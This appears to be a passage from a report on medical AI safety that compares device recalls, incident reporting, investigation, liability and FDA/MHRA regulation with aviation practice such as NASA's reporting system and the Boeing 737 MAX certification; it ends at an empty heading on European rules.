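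Suppose manufacturers recall 1% of devices in each year after clearance. After ten years, 10% of the devices will have been recalled, a tenth of them in the first year. If a newer group of identical devices is followed for only two years, 2% will have been recalled, half of them in the first year. The newer group seems worse by Lee's measure (the share of recalls that came in the first year) and better by Lin's (the share of devices recalled), although the risk is the same.

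The usual baseline for recall rates comes from *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021), which followed 28,246 devices with 510(k) clearance for between two and twelve years. Manufacturers recalled 10.7% of them. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* implies a similar figure, 11% to 12%, for devices cleared from 2003 to 2018. Many AI devices have not been on sale long enough for a fair comparison with either figure.

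Dubin and colleagues also counted all recalls of a device on the same date as one recall, whereas Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device separately. A single early problem that affected several products could therefore add several early recalls to Lee's total.

Comparing the chance of a first recall within a set time is fairer. Lee and colleagues put this chance at 3.4% within one year and 8.2% within five years for AI devices. Dubin and colleagues put it at 12.6% within nine years for all 510(k) devices, which would be about 7% within five years if recalls came at a steady pace. By this rough estimate, the chance of a first recall is not very different for AI devices.

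Even that comparison mixes different kinds of product. About three-quarters of AI devices are in radiology, where Dubin and colleagues found recalls for 16% of devices, more than in most specialties. But about three-quarters of AI devices also consist only of software, which manufacturers seldom recall. None of these studies compared AI devices with conventional ones of the same age and type, which would be a better test.

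### Do injury reports give early warning of recalls?

Lin and colleagues found recalls for 39% of devices that had reports in MAUDE and 4% of those that didn't. Reports may prompt manufacturers to act, but widely used devices are also likely to have more reports and more recalls. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some matches may have failed because names differed between databases. If that doesn't explain the missing matches, the manufacturers of about half the recalled devices learned of the problem in some way that these public records don't show.

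Recalls can also take years to resolve. When Lee and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2024, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

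## Can AI errors be reported and investigated as air incidents are?

MAUDE relies mainly on manufacturers to report problems with their own products, while aviation's best-known reporting system relies on pilots, controllers and mechanics to describe what they saw or did. The aviation system began after a warning failed to reach the pilots who needed it.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, near Washington, when it hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died (Keller and Hooey, 2021, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*). The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Official investigators blamed confusing air traffic terms and an approach chart that showed the height limits badly.

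Investigators then learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. The crew reported the incident to United's new internal safety programme, and United warned its own pilots. But NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that no system existed for passing such a warning to other airlines.

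The FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975 but soon saw that pilots would hesitate to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. It asked NASA, a research agency with no power to punish anyone, to run the programme. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA still provides most of the money, and a committee of pilots' unions, airlines and other users advises on how the system works. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* gives that committee much of the credit for persuading people to use the system.

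### What happens to one report

Suppose a pilot lands at Los Angeles in heavy rain and nearly turns onto a closed stretch of pavement because she didn't see the X painted on it. She reports this on a form, online or on paper, with her name and address in a strip at the top.

Two analysts read the report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can tell a real hazard from a complaint. If they find one, they remove anything that could identify the pilot and send an alert to whoever can fix the hazard, in this case the airport.

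The analysts also combine reports about the same event and choose some for fuller study. An analyst may phone the pilot to ask what she could see and what she expected. NASA then sends back the strip with her name on it as proof that she reported, and destroys the original report. It puts a coded version without names into a public database and may include the story in a monthly newsletter for pilots.

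The pilot is invented, but NASA did send an alert about markings at Los Angeles in 2023. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the airport replied that the area met the official standards but that the markings could be hard to see in bad weather. An inspection against those standards might therefore have missed the problem. The airport promised to repaint the X, make it larger and move it closer to the runway.

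A pilot who reports her own violation gets only limited immunity. The FAA can still find that she broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if the violation was inadvertent, she has no other violation in the past five years and she reported it within ten days. The policy excludes crimes, accidents and cases that suggest a pilot is incompetent, so it works best for near misses. Hospitals, by contrast, often discover an error because a patient has already been hurt.

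In its first years the system received about 400 reports a month, and it now usually receives more than 10,000. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports. NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert, and it acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented. It also warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, so a rise in reports about one airport doesn't prove the airport has become more dangerous.

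### What hospitals copied

American veterans' hospitals copied the pilots' reporting system most directly. In 2000 the Department of Veterans Affairs agreed with NASA to set up a confidential Patient Safety Reporting System, which staff could use as well as the department's own reporting system. NASA would receive the reports and remove the names, as it did for pilots. The veterans' system never gained the standing of the pilots' system. When NASA described its work in 2026, the only other reporting system it mentioned running besides the one for pilots was one for railroads.

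One difficulty may have been that many hospital hazards are local. If two drugs with similar labels sit side by side in a ward's cupboard, a nurse can get them moved by telling the ward manager. A report to NASA with the hospital's name removed won't get them moved. But pilots from every airline use the same approach chart, so a mistake in it affects them all. Clinical AI is more like the chart, since hundreds of hospitals can use the same program, and an error found at one may matter to all of them.

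England's National Reporting and Learning System, which opened in 2003, was much larger. It eventually received more than two million reports a year, many of them about common events such as falls. Clinical staff reviewed the reports of deaths and severe harm, and the health service sent hospitals national alerts. A newer service, Learn from Patient Safety Events, fully replaced the older system in 2024 and made it easier for general practices and other services outside hospitals to take part.

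No health service could investigate every patient's fall as thoroughly as a near collision between aircraft. England's two million reports a year amounted to nearly 8,000 per working day, compared with the 408 per working day that NASA received in 2023. Having two people spend five minutes each on every report, which is roughly equivalent to NASA's first screening, would have required about 180 full-time staff.

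In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), Carl Macrae, a British researcher who had studied how airlines investigate incidents, argued that health care had copied the collection of reports more successfully than the work that should follow. Hospitals encouraged staff to report everything and treated a high number of reports as a sign of a good safety culture. Airlines' safety staff used a report as a reason to start asking questions, and they were most interested in serious or surprising events. Macrae's criticism doesn't mean that hospitals should discourage reports, since a hospital may receive very few because its staff are afraid to report. But the number of reports doesn't show whether anyone fixed the problems they described.

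The United States chose to protect reports legally rather than create a single national reporting system. A 2005 law created patient safety organisations, independent bodies to which hospitals can send reports and analyses. Lawyers generally can't use this material in court. The protection differs from a pilot's. It covers the report, but the patient can still sue over the injury and use the medical record as evidence, and an employer can still discipline a nurse over facts it learned elsewhere.

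Some of these organisations have collected many reports. The one that belongs to ECRI, an American nonprofit that tests medical devices, has more than 8 million, over three times as many as NASA's aviation system has received in 50 years. But the United States has many such organisations, so reports about the same fault can end up in different places.

Many events are never reported. The US health department's inspector general found in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the harmful events that Medicare patients experienced. Staff often had not thought of the missed events as something to report.

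Airlines have in-house systems too, and NASA's description of their weaknesses fits hospitals well. Fear of lawsuits can distort an organisation's investigation of itself, and managers may be tempted to bury an embarrassing finding. Unless someone shares the lesson, other organisations miss it, as happened with United's warning in 1974. Most American airlines with in-house programmes pass their reports on to NASA.

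### Where to report an AI error

In August 2026 ECRI opened its Problem Reporting Network to errors and near misses involving AI. The network has taken reports about medical devices since 1972. It is free and confidential, and it accepts reports about any AI tool in patient care, including the note-writing tools that MAUDE mostly leaves out. ECRI's engineers and clinicians review each report, investigate it and tell the person who sent it what they found. If they identify a risk, they issue a hazard report to hospitals, manufacturers and regulators.

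ECRI's reporting system is closer to NASA's than MAUDE is, because ECRI is independent and promises to answer reports. But ECRI can't give a doctor immunity from her employer or her licensing board. It also has no equivalent of the FAA, which pays for NASA's system and is already in contact with everyone who needs to act.

ECRI published a small survey with the announcement. The 124 respondents were mostly people who lead hospitals' work on quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The tools they encountered most often were ones that write notes.

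Like the counts in MAUDE, these figures can't give an error rate, and people who had seen a problem may have been more willing to answer. The more useful finding is that 35% were unsure whether they had seen one, even though the respondents were largely people whose job is to know about safety problems.

Britain's Yellow Card scheme, run by the medicines and devices regulator (the MHRA), began in 1964 after the thalidomide disaster as a way for doctors to report suspected side effects of drugs. It now also takes reports about medical devices, including software and AI that count as devices. Many clinicians don't know this, perhaps because they still associate the name with drugs.

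In their guidance, the Joint Commission and CHAI ask American hospitals to report AI safety events voluntarily, with identifying details removed. The reports are meant to go through existing channels such as patient safety organisations, and the guidance doesn't create a new national one.

| System | Who runs it | Protection for the person reporting | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA | Confidentiality and limited immunity | Alerts, newsletter, public database |
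| England's national system | The health service | Confidentiality | National alerts |
| US patient safety organisations | Many separate bodies | Legal privilege for the report | Analysis for member hospitals |
| ECRI's network | A nonprofit | Confidentiality | A reply to each reporter, hazard reports |
| Yellow Card | The UK regulator | Confidentiality | Safety warnings and action on products |

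None of the medical reporting systems has all the features of NASA's. Adding a box marked "AI" to an existing form is easy and would at least make AI reports easier to find later. The form also needs to ask for the product's name and version, because without them an analyst can't tell whether ten hospitals have the same fault or ten different ones.

### Errors that nobody notices

A pilot who descends too early will usually find out, as the United crew did after they landed. A doctor who relies on a wrong AI output may never learn of it, and a better form or a stronger promise of immunity won't help doctors report errors they don't know about.

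Suppose a hypothetical AI image reader checks 10,000 people and misses ten of the 100 cancers among them. The radiologist who clears those ten people doesn't know there is an error to report. The cancers are found over the next two years, probably by other doctors. To report the AI's error, a doctor must look back at the old scan, learn that an AI had read it, and think the miss worth reporting. If each of these steps happens half the time, the ten missed cancers will produce about one report.

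Errors by note-writing tools are even harder to report, because omissions are hard to notice. If a tool leaves out that a patient's father died young of a heart problem, the next doctor sees no sign that anything is missing. If the tool had invented a heart problem for the patient, she might notice it when she next read her record.

Even a doctor who notices an error may not think of it as an incident, and may simply correct the note as she would a typing mistake. One correction is trivial, but if the same tool drops the word "no" from "no chest pain" in hundreds of clinics, someone ought to know about the pattern.

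Another airline method suits these errors better. Many airlines routinely download data from ordinary flights and use software to search it for events such as an unusually steep approach, whether or not the crew noticed anything. Pilots' unions generally agreed on condition that airlines use the data to improve safety and not to punish crews.

A hospital could do something similar with an image reader by listing every patient diagnosed with cancer within two years of a scan the program had cleared. All ten missed cancers would appear on that list if the patients were still in the hospital's records, and nobody would have to report anything. A radiologist would then look at the old scans to see whether the cancers had been visible. Researchers used the American mammography registries to check the early detection software this way.

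For note-writing tools, staff could compare a random sample of notes with recordings of the consultations, with patients' consent. If one note in 50 left out something important, a sample of 200 would contain about four such notes, and the chance of finding none would be about 2%. Checking all 200 would take 50 hours, at 15 minutes each. A large hospital could spare the time, but a family practice with three doctors would need the vendor or an outside body to do it.

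Reports would still matter, because a search finds only the problems someone thought to look for. A nurse may notice one that no one would have written a query for, such as a program's alerts always arriving during the shift handover, when nobody reads them.

### Independent investigators

England created the nearest thing in medicine to an air accident investigator. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, which started work in 2017, was modelled on Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. Its first chief, Keith Conradi, had led the air accidents branch. In October 2023 the healthcare branch became a legally independent body, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB).

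HSSIB looks for causes across the health service and does not decide who was at fault. The law keeps what staff tell its investigators confidential in most circumstances, so a nurse can admit she skipped a check without expecting her words to be used in court. Like the NTSB, HSSIB can recommend changes but can't impose them, though organisations must reply to its recommendations.

HSSIB's independence may not last. A review of patient safety bodies by Penny Dash, which the government published in July 2025, recommended moving HSSIB into the Care Quality Commission, and the government agreed. Dash argued that England had too many safety bodies making too many recommendations for hospitals to follow. That is a real problem, since a hospital that hasn't read its existing recommendations won't gain much from another. But the commission inspects hospitals and can prosecute them, and the FAA gave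 its reporting system to NASA because people don't confide in an agency that can punish them. Legal protection for witnesses could survive the move, but staff would also need to trust it before they spoke openly.

HSSIB was still publishing under its own name on 10 September 2026, with Rosie Benneyworth as interim chief executive. In HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), she said it had recently begun investigating the use of "ambient voice technology" (note-writing tools) in hospitals. She called these tools a good example of AI whose use is growing quickly while its effects on patient safety are not fully understood. The commission had just published proposals for regulating medical AI in Britain.

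HSSIB can investigate a concern before any harm has occurred, whereas air accident investigators usually start after a crash. This suits note-writing tools because their errors are so rarely reported. HSSIB's investigators can watch clinics at work and ask doctors how carefully they read a draft before signing it. They can also compare several hospitals, which a single hospital's own inquiry can't do.

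Campaigners in the United States have sought for some years a broader body than the AI auditor that Bondi-Kelly and colleagues propose. Members of Congress introduced a bill for a National Patient Safety Board in 2022 and again in 2024, but it did not pass. The board would have studied all kinds of harm to patients, using data as well as individual cases, without punishing hospitals.

A general board has an advantage over one that handles only AI. When patients are hurt, as some were in sinus surgery with the TruDi system, nobody knows at first whether the software, the staffing or the layout of the ward was to blame. An AI board would have to decide that a case was about AI before investigating it. But a general board would need to hire people who can examine a machine-learning model, and it would compete for them with technology companies.

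Neither kind of board could investigate every error. The NTSB can investigate each airline crash because there are so few, but a widely used image reader may miss cancers every day in normal operation. A board would have to choose cases that might reveal something new, as Macrae recommended for incident reports, and leave measuring error rates to routine monitoring.

### What an AI log would have to record

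Investigators know to the second when Air France 447's autopilot disconnected, because a flight recorder survived nearly two years on the seabed. For most clinical AI, no rule yet requires records that complete. If a head CT program fails to flag a bleed, an investigator would need the following records.

| Record | Question it would help answer |
|---|---|
| The scan exactly as the program received it | Was an image missing or mislabelled? |
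| Software version and alert threshold | Did an update or a local setting change the result? |
| The output, any score, and the time | Did the program miss the bleed or flag it late? |
| Scans the program skipped or failed to process | Did silence mean "nothing found" or "not checked"? |
| What appeared on the radiologist's screen | Could she have seen a flag? |
| What she opened, dismissed or changed | Did she read the scan before the result? |
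| The patient's later diagnosis | Was the output wrong at all? |

Software companies may keep the first few of these for their own purposes. Records of what the person saw and did are easier to overlook, and Air France 447 shows why they should be required. Its recorder stored what the captain's instruments displayed, but not everything displayed on the other side of the cockpit, where the pilot at the controls was sitting. The French investigators therefore couldn't be certain what guidance his flight director was displaying, and they asked regulators to require cameras pointed at the instruments.

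A language model needs a longer log because it can answer the same question differently the second time, so an investigator can't rely on asking again. The log would have to include the full exchange, the developer's hidden instructions, any documents the model looked up and the model's exact version. Even then, the company may have withdrawn that version by the time a patient's injury comes to light.

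The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and companies and users must keep the logs for at least six months. For medical devices, this requirement and the one on human oversight don't apply until August 2028. Six months is long enough for a missed bleed, which usually becomes apparent within days, but a cancer the program missed on a mammogram may not appear for two years. A hospital that wants to investigate such cancers will have to keep its logs for longer than six months.

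Protecting patients' privacy can make AI errors harder to investigate. Some note-writing tools delete the recording soon after they draft the note, which protects patients if someone breaks into the company's servers but also destroys the only evidence of what the patient said. Aviation had a similar argument over cockpit voice recorders, which pilots disliked. US law now forbids the NTSB to release the recordings to the public, but the agency can publish transcripts of the relevant parts. A hospital could likewise keep a small random sample of recordings under strict limits and delete the rest.

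Doctors also have reason to dislike detailed logs, because patients' lawyers could use them in lawsuits. A record that a radiologist spent four seconds on a scan would be even more useful to a patient's lawyer than to an investigator trying to understand automation bias.

### Just culture and the lawsuit

HIT Consultant (2026) reports that ECRI's annual review of threats to patients ranked AI diagnosis first and listed, lower down, a "culture of blame" that discourages health workers from reporting. A just culture is meant to fix that, but when AI is involved, someone first has to decide whose mistake it was.

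American courts generally judge a doctor's negligence by what a reasonable doctor would have done. Under this standard, a doctor could be found negligent for following a bad AI recommendation or, once a tool is in common use, for ignoring a good one. David Simon, a law professor, told Medical Economics (2025) that AI would probably change the standard gradually, one specialty at a time.

Vendors try to protect themselves by contract. Medical Economics (2026) describes broad disclaimers as standard and says many practices sign without knowing what happens if the AI contributes to an error. Such terms can shield a vendor from liability. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death after the use of a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not held liable because its licence left the final medical decisions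 to doctors.

*Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (KevinMD, 2026), by a contributor who used to give independent medical opinions under Texas law, argues that it is unfair to give doctors a reviewer's liability when they have only a few seconds to sign a finished note. Real review requires the records, enough time to compare them and the authority to disagree, and these doctors have none of the three. Lisanne Bainbridge made much the same complaint about plant operators in 1983.

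The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' group, published a framework in October 2026 that would divide responsibility among doctors, AI developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. The AMA argues that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when they control so little of how the tools are built and introduced (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets indemnification clauses, in which a buyer agrees to cover the vendor's legal costs (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

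In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants vendors to carry enough insurance and to disclose their products' limits and performance. The AMA would make hospitals and insurers responsible for harm caused by products they require doctors to use.

The last proposal is the easiest to defend, because a doctor can hardly be blamed for choosing a tool they can't refuse. Hospitals agree with part of the AMA's case. They generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring how their systems perform, since hospitals often can't examine how those systems work. But AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has asked the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

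In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors, issued guidance that put more of the responsibility on doctors. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, told Law360 that this emphasis surprised him, and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly. But the boards' position has some logic, because the doctor is the last person who can stop a wrong output from reaching the patient, and may check less carefully if they expect no consequences. The cockpit experiments offer only limited support for that worry.

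The words "as intended" are a bigger weakness in the AMA's proposal. The instructions for Cardiologs, the heart-rhythm program, tell clinicians not to use its output as their primary interpretation. A tired doctor who accepts the output without reading the trace has ignored the instructions and might lose the protection, even though automation bias makes this lapse likely. Vendors could also write instructions so demanding that almost nobody follows them. A law would need to take into account how people can realistically use a product and whether the vendor tested it that way.

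Moving liability to vendors would give them a stronger reason to fix faults, but it could also make them less open about those faults, because a vendor that expects to be sued over every reported error will word its incident reports carefully. In the TruDi lawsuits, protective orders already keep evidence from the public.

England removes one of these pressures, because patients who sue over hospital care usually claim against the hospital, and a national body, NHS Resolution, handles the claims. In September 2026 it published guidance on how its schemes apply when staff use AI. Yet doctors in England still fear blame, and the schemes can't protect them from prosecution or from losing their licence. In 2015 a court convicted a trainee paediatrician, Hadiza Bawa-Garba, of manslaughter over the death of a six-year-old boy on a badly stretched ward, and in 2018 judges removed her from the medical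 register and then restored her. Many doctors said the case had made them more reluctant to write honestly about their mistakes.

Aviation separates compensation from blame more completely. Under the Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights, an airline must pay for proven losses from a passenger's accidental death or injury, up to roughly $200,000, even if no one shows that the airline was at fault.

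New Zealand has a comparable arrangement for medical injuries. Since 1974 a public fund has compensated people for accidents, and patients injured by treatment can claim from it without proving negligence, though they mostly give up the right to sue. A patient whose cancer an AI program missed could in principle be compensated without a court deciding whether the radiologist or the software was to blame. The patient would still have to show that the treatment caused an injury, which is hard to do if nobody kept the program's log. Because the fund pays, the company that sold the program also has less financial reason to prevent further missed cancers, unless a regulator makes it act.

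## Do regulators approve and monitor medical AI as they do aircraft?

Lawsuits and compensation come after a patient is hurt, but regulators can act earlier by keeping a product off the market or ordering a company to repair it. The FAA has these powers over aircraft and the FDA has them over medical devices, but the two agencies use them very differently.

### From application to sale

A company that wants to sell a new airliner first agrees with the FAA on which safety rules apply and how it will show that the design meets each one. Years of analysis, ground tests and test flights follow. If the results satisfy the FAA, it issues a type certificate for the design, and every aircraft built to that design needs its own certificate of airworthiness. A board of FAA specialists also decides what training pilots need before they fly the type. If a dangerous fault turns up later, the FAA can issue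 an airworthiness directive, a legal order to inspect or repair the aircraft by a set date or stop flying it.

On the 510(k) route, a manufacturer compares its AI device with an older product, called the predicate. The manufacturer must show that the new device has the same intended use and is as safe and effective as the predicate, and that any new technology doesn't raise different questions about safety. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers.

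| Step | Airliner | AI device with 510(k) clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Safety rules for that class of aircraft | A similar device already on sale |
| Main evidence | Analysis, ground tests, test flights | Often tests on stored patient data |
| Training of users | The FAA sets a minimum | The hospital usually decides |
| Later changes | The FAA or its delegates approve them | Significant ones need a new clearance, unless the FDA has approved a plan for them |
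| Dangerous faults | The FAA orders repairs | The manufacturer usually starts a recall |

The predicate doesn't need to contain any AI. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, said in the Reuters investigation reprinted by Tuoi Tre News that makers of AI devices satisfy the FDA by citing older devices without AI. The FDA has long let companies present a new device as an update of an old one, but Everhart thinks AI makes this riskier. Products with no suitable predicate take a different route. One of these was IDx-DR, the retinal screening program, whose maker ran a trial on patients first.

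Congress created the 510(k) route in 1976, when most devices were physical objects that changed slowly, and did not borrow it from aviation. But aircraft makers can also build on an older approval, and the Boeing 737 MAX showed that doing so can be disastrous.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in 2017 as an amendment to the same type certificate. The MAX had larger engines mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The software followed fixed rules and had not learned from data.

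The US House transportation committee's final report, from September 2020, describes how the approval went wrong. Boeing wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed the training. Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had made the software more powerful and extended it to low speeds.

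MCAS took its readings from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure how steeply the wing meets the air. Boeing assumed that if the sensor failed, pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. One of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and considered the result catastrophic.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft hit the sea near Jakarta, killing 189 people. The FAA ordered a change to the flight manual but let the MAX keep flying, although its analysis in December estimated that the fleet could have 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, and most other countries soon followed. The FAA grounded it on 13 March.

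The American grounding lasted 20 months. Before the MAX could fly again, the FAA required Boeing to make MCAS compare readings from both sensors and to limit how often the system could act. The agency also required pilots to train in a simulator. Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems.

### What the MAX has in common with medical AI

The MAX's derivative design has the clearest counterpart in medical AI. TruDi, the sinus surgery system, was also an existing product to which its seller added new software. Building on an older approval can be reasonable because it lets reviewers concentrate on what is new, but on the MAX they didn't look closely enough at the new part. When an AI product cites a predicate without AI, the new part may be the one that produces the diagnosis, and reviewers can learn little about its accuracy from the predicate's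 record.

Doctors usually know when they are using an AI product because its seller has advertised it to them, so few are in the position of the MAX pilots. The exception is AI built into other equipment. Some MRI scanners use AI to sharpen images before a radiologist sees them, and the radiologist may not know what the software changed.

Reliance on one sensor matters more for automated insulin pumps than for an image reader, which can't act on its own. Most of these pumps adjust the dose using a single glucose sensor. If the sensor reads too high, the pump may deliver insulin the patient doesn't need. Patients would have to wear a second sensor for the pump to cross-check the readings.

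Boeing employees did much of the checking on the MAX for the FAA. Congress had encouraged this arrangement because the agency couldn't inspect everything itself. The FDA depends on manufacturers' test results, but its own staff review most applications. Britain delegates more to manufacturers. Many AI products there are in Class I, the lowest risk class, and their manufacturers declare for themselves that they meet the rules, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The FDA expects neither an application nor registration for some wellness and self-management software, as the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains.

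Medicine has no good counterpart to the worldwide grounding of the 737 MAX. Regulators knew where every MAX was, and airlines had other aircraft. A vendor might be able to switch off an online program within minutes, but hospitals would need another way to do the work. Each hospital has to decide for itself when to stop using software that the FDA doesn't review, such as the original Epic sepsis model. The FAA's delay after the first MAX crash also shows that the power to ground an aircraft helps only if the regulator uses it in time.

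Regulators treat much assistive AI as a moderate risk because a doctor makes the final decision. The closest parallel in aviation may be Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS. According to a 2019 NTSB report, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", partly because it expected crews to correct it. Relying on doctors is reasonable if they catch the program's mistakes, but in the mammography experiments experienced readers missed many cancers that the program had not marked.

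### Approving changes in advance

Developers can retrain a medical AI program far more often than an aircraft maker redesigns an aircraft. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets it instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without another application.

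Suppose a company makes a program that flags bleeding on head CT scans and has a plan that lets it retrain the program for new scanner models. Each new version must find at least 90% of the bleeds in 200 stored cases and raise no more false alarms than before. The company can release a version that finds 184 of the 200 (92%) if it also meets the false-alarm limit, but not one that finds only 176 (88%).

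The plan wouldn't allow an update that also looked for skull fractures, even if it was very accurate, because the FDA has never assessed the program for that use. It also wouldn't allow the company to tell hospitals that a radiologist no longer needs to read the scans the program clears.

The wording of a plan can matter as much as the tests. If a plan allowed each version to be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, five updates could reduce sensitivity from 92% to 87% without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one the FDA cleared would prevent this. Similarly, the 2022 law requires another company that uses the program as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA cleared, not with one updated under the plan.

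Medicine gives manufacturers more freedom to update their AI than aviation plans to. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, would require a safety assessment of every new version of an AI system in an aircraft. Under an FDA change control plan, the company runs the tests and decides whether its own update has passed. This is the nearest equivalent in American medical regulation to Boeing's delegated checking, except that the FDA has agreed to the tests beforehand.

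### After the sale

The FAA expects manufacturers and airlines to monitor an aircraft's systems for as long as it flies. The FDA has no general rule requiring manufacturers to measure whether an AI device remains accurate after sale, although it can require this for particular devices. Injury reports are a poor substitute for this monitoring because they seldom reveal a gradual loss of accuracy.

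In 2025 the FDA asked for advice on how to monitor AI devices in use. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (2025) reports that the agency noted companies test many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which don't predict how a device will behave in a clinic. The request proposed no new rules.

Hospitals and manufacturers disagreed about whether current monitoring of medical AI is adequate. The American Hospital Association wrote that the system leaves gaps once a device is in use, and asked the FDA to adapt its injury reports to problems specific to AI. AdvaMed, which represents device manufacturers, said the existing rules on quality management already provide "robust mechanisms", MedTech Dive reported. It warned that duplicating them could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association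 wanted extra monitoring only in special circumstances.

AdvaMed is right that a program that measures lung volume doesn't need the same monitoring as one that clears scans on its own. But existing quality rules did not produce the kind of evidence the FDA was asking for. Manufacturers often can't get that evidence without hospitals' help, because they need to know patients' later diagnoses.

The FDA has also lost some of the people who would assess that evidence. In early 2025, its imaging and software unit had about 40 AI scientists, who tried to "break" AI models by testing them in many clinical situations and checked whether performance deteriorated over time. About 15 left or lost their jobs during the Trump administration's cost-cutting that year, current and former staff told Reuters. A separate unit that wrote policy on digital devices lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. Two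 former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled.

The health department, which oversees the FDA, told Reuters the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to other products and is still recruiting. The staff figures come from insiders, and nobody has shown that the departures led the FDA to clear an unsafe device. The MAX still gives reason for concern, because the FAA's staff could not judge MCAS properly without understanding what it did. One former FDA employee said some senior regulators had "no idea how these technologies work" and relied on the specialists to explain them.

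### Learner plates for British AI

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent panel that the MHRA set up in September 2025, published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. It thinks the current rules suit products that stay the same, which regulators can assess once. AI products may change quickly and perform differently from one hospital to the next.

The Commission's main proposal is staged authorisation. Hospitals that showed they were ready would use a new product under close supervision and extra controls while the manufacturer gathered evidence for full authorisation. The Commission also wants the MHRA to be able to approve planned changes in advance, as the FDA does.

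Once a product was in use, manufacturers would report on its performance more regularly and tell the MHRA if it got worse. The Commission also recommends improving the Yellow Card scheme, letting the public search for safety information about each device, and fining manufacturers that break the law. According to HTN, the Commission also wants the rules to address the weaknesses of self-declared Class I.

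MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares staged authorisation to the L-plates on a learner driver's car and does not mention aviation. Airliners don't reach passengers in stages, since an airline can't sell tickets on an aircraft that is still earning its type certificate. One recommendation is distantly linked to flying. The Commission wants the MHRA to advise manufacturers on human factors, the study of how people use equipment, which grew partly out of research on military cockpits in the Second World War. HSSIB welcomed this recommendation. If manufacturers followed the advice, they would have to test how doctors respond to a wrong output. Boeing had similar evidence in its test pilot's slow response and should have acted on it.

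Supervised use would work best where mistakes come to light quickly, as missed bleeds on head CTs do. It would work less well in breast screening, where perhaps 80 of every 10,000 women have cancer. If the program flags 72 of those 80, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity could be from about 81% to 96%. Some of the eight missed cancers might also appear only after the supervised stage had ended. A mediocre program could therefore easily pass a short supervised stage, although a very bad one would fail.

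In the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Research Engagement Report*, 77% of patients and members of the public who answered a call for evidence thought the current rules too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents thought them too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. The 761 people and organisations who replied chose to take part, so they may hold stronger views than most.

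The recommendations aren't binding. When the MHRA published them, it said in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) that a response from across government would "follow separately". Jennifer Dixon runs the Health Foundation, the charity that did research for the Commission. She thinks the real test will be whether the NHS has the staff and systems to monitor AI on the scale it now needs.

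### Two sets of European rules

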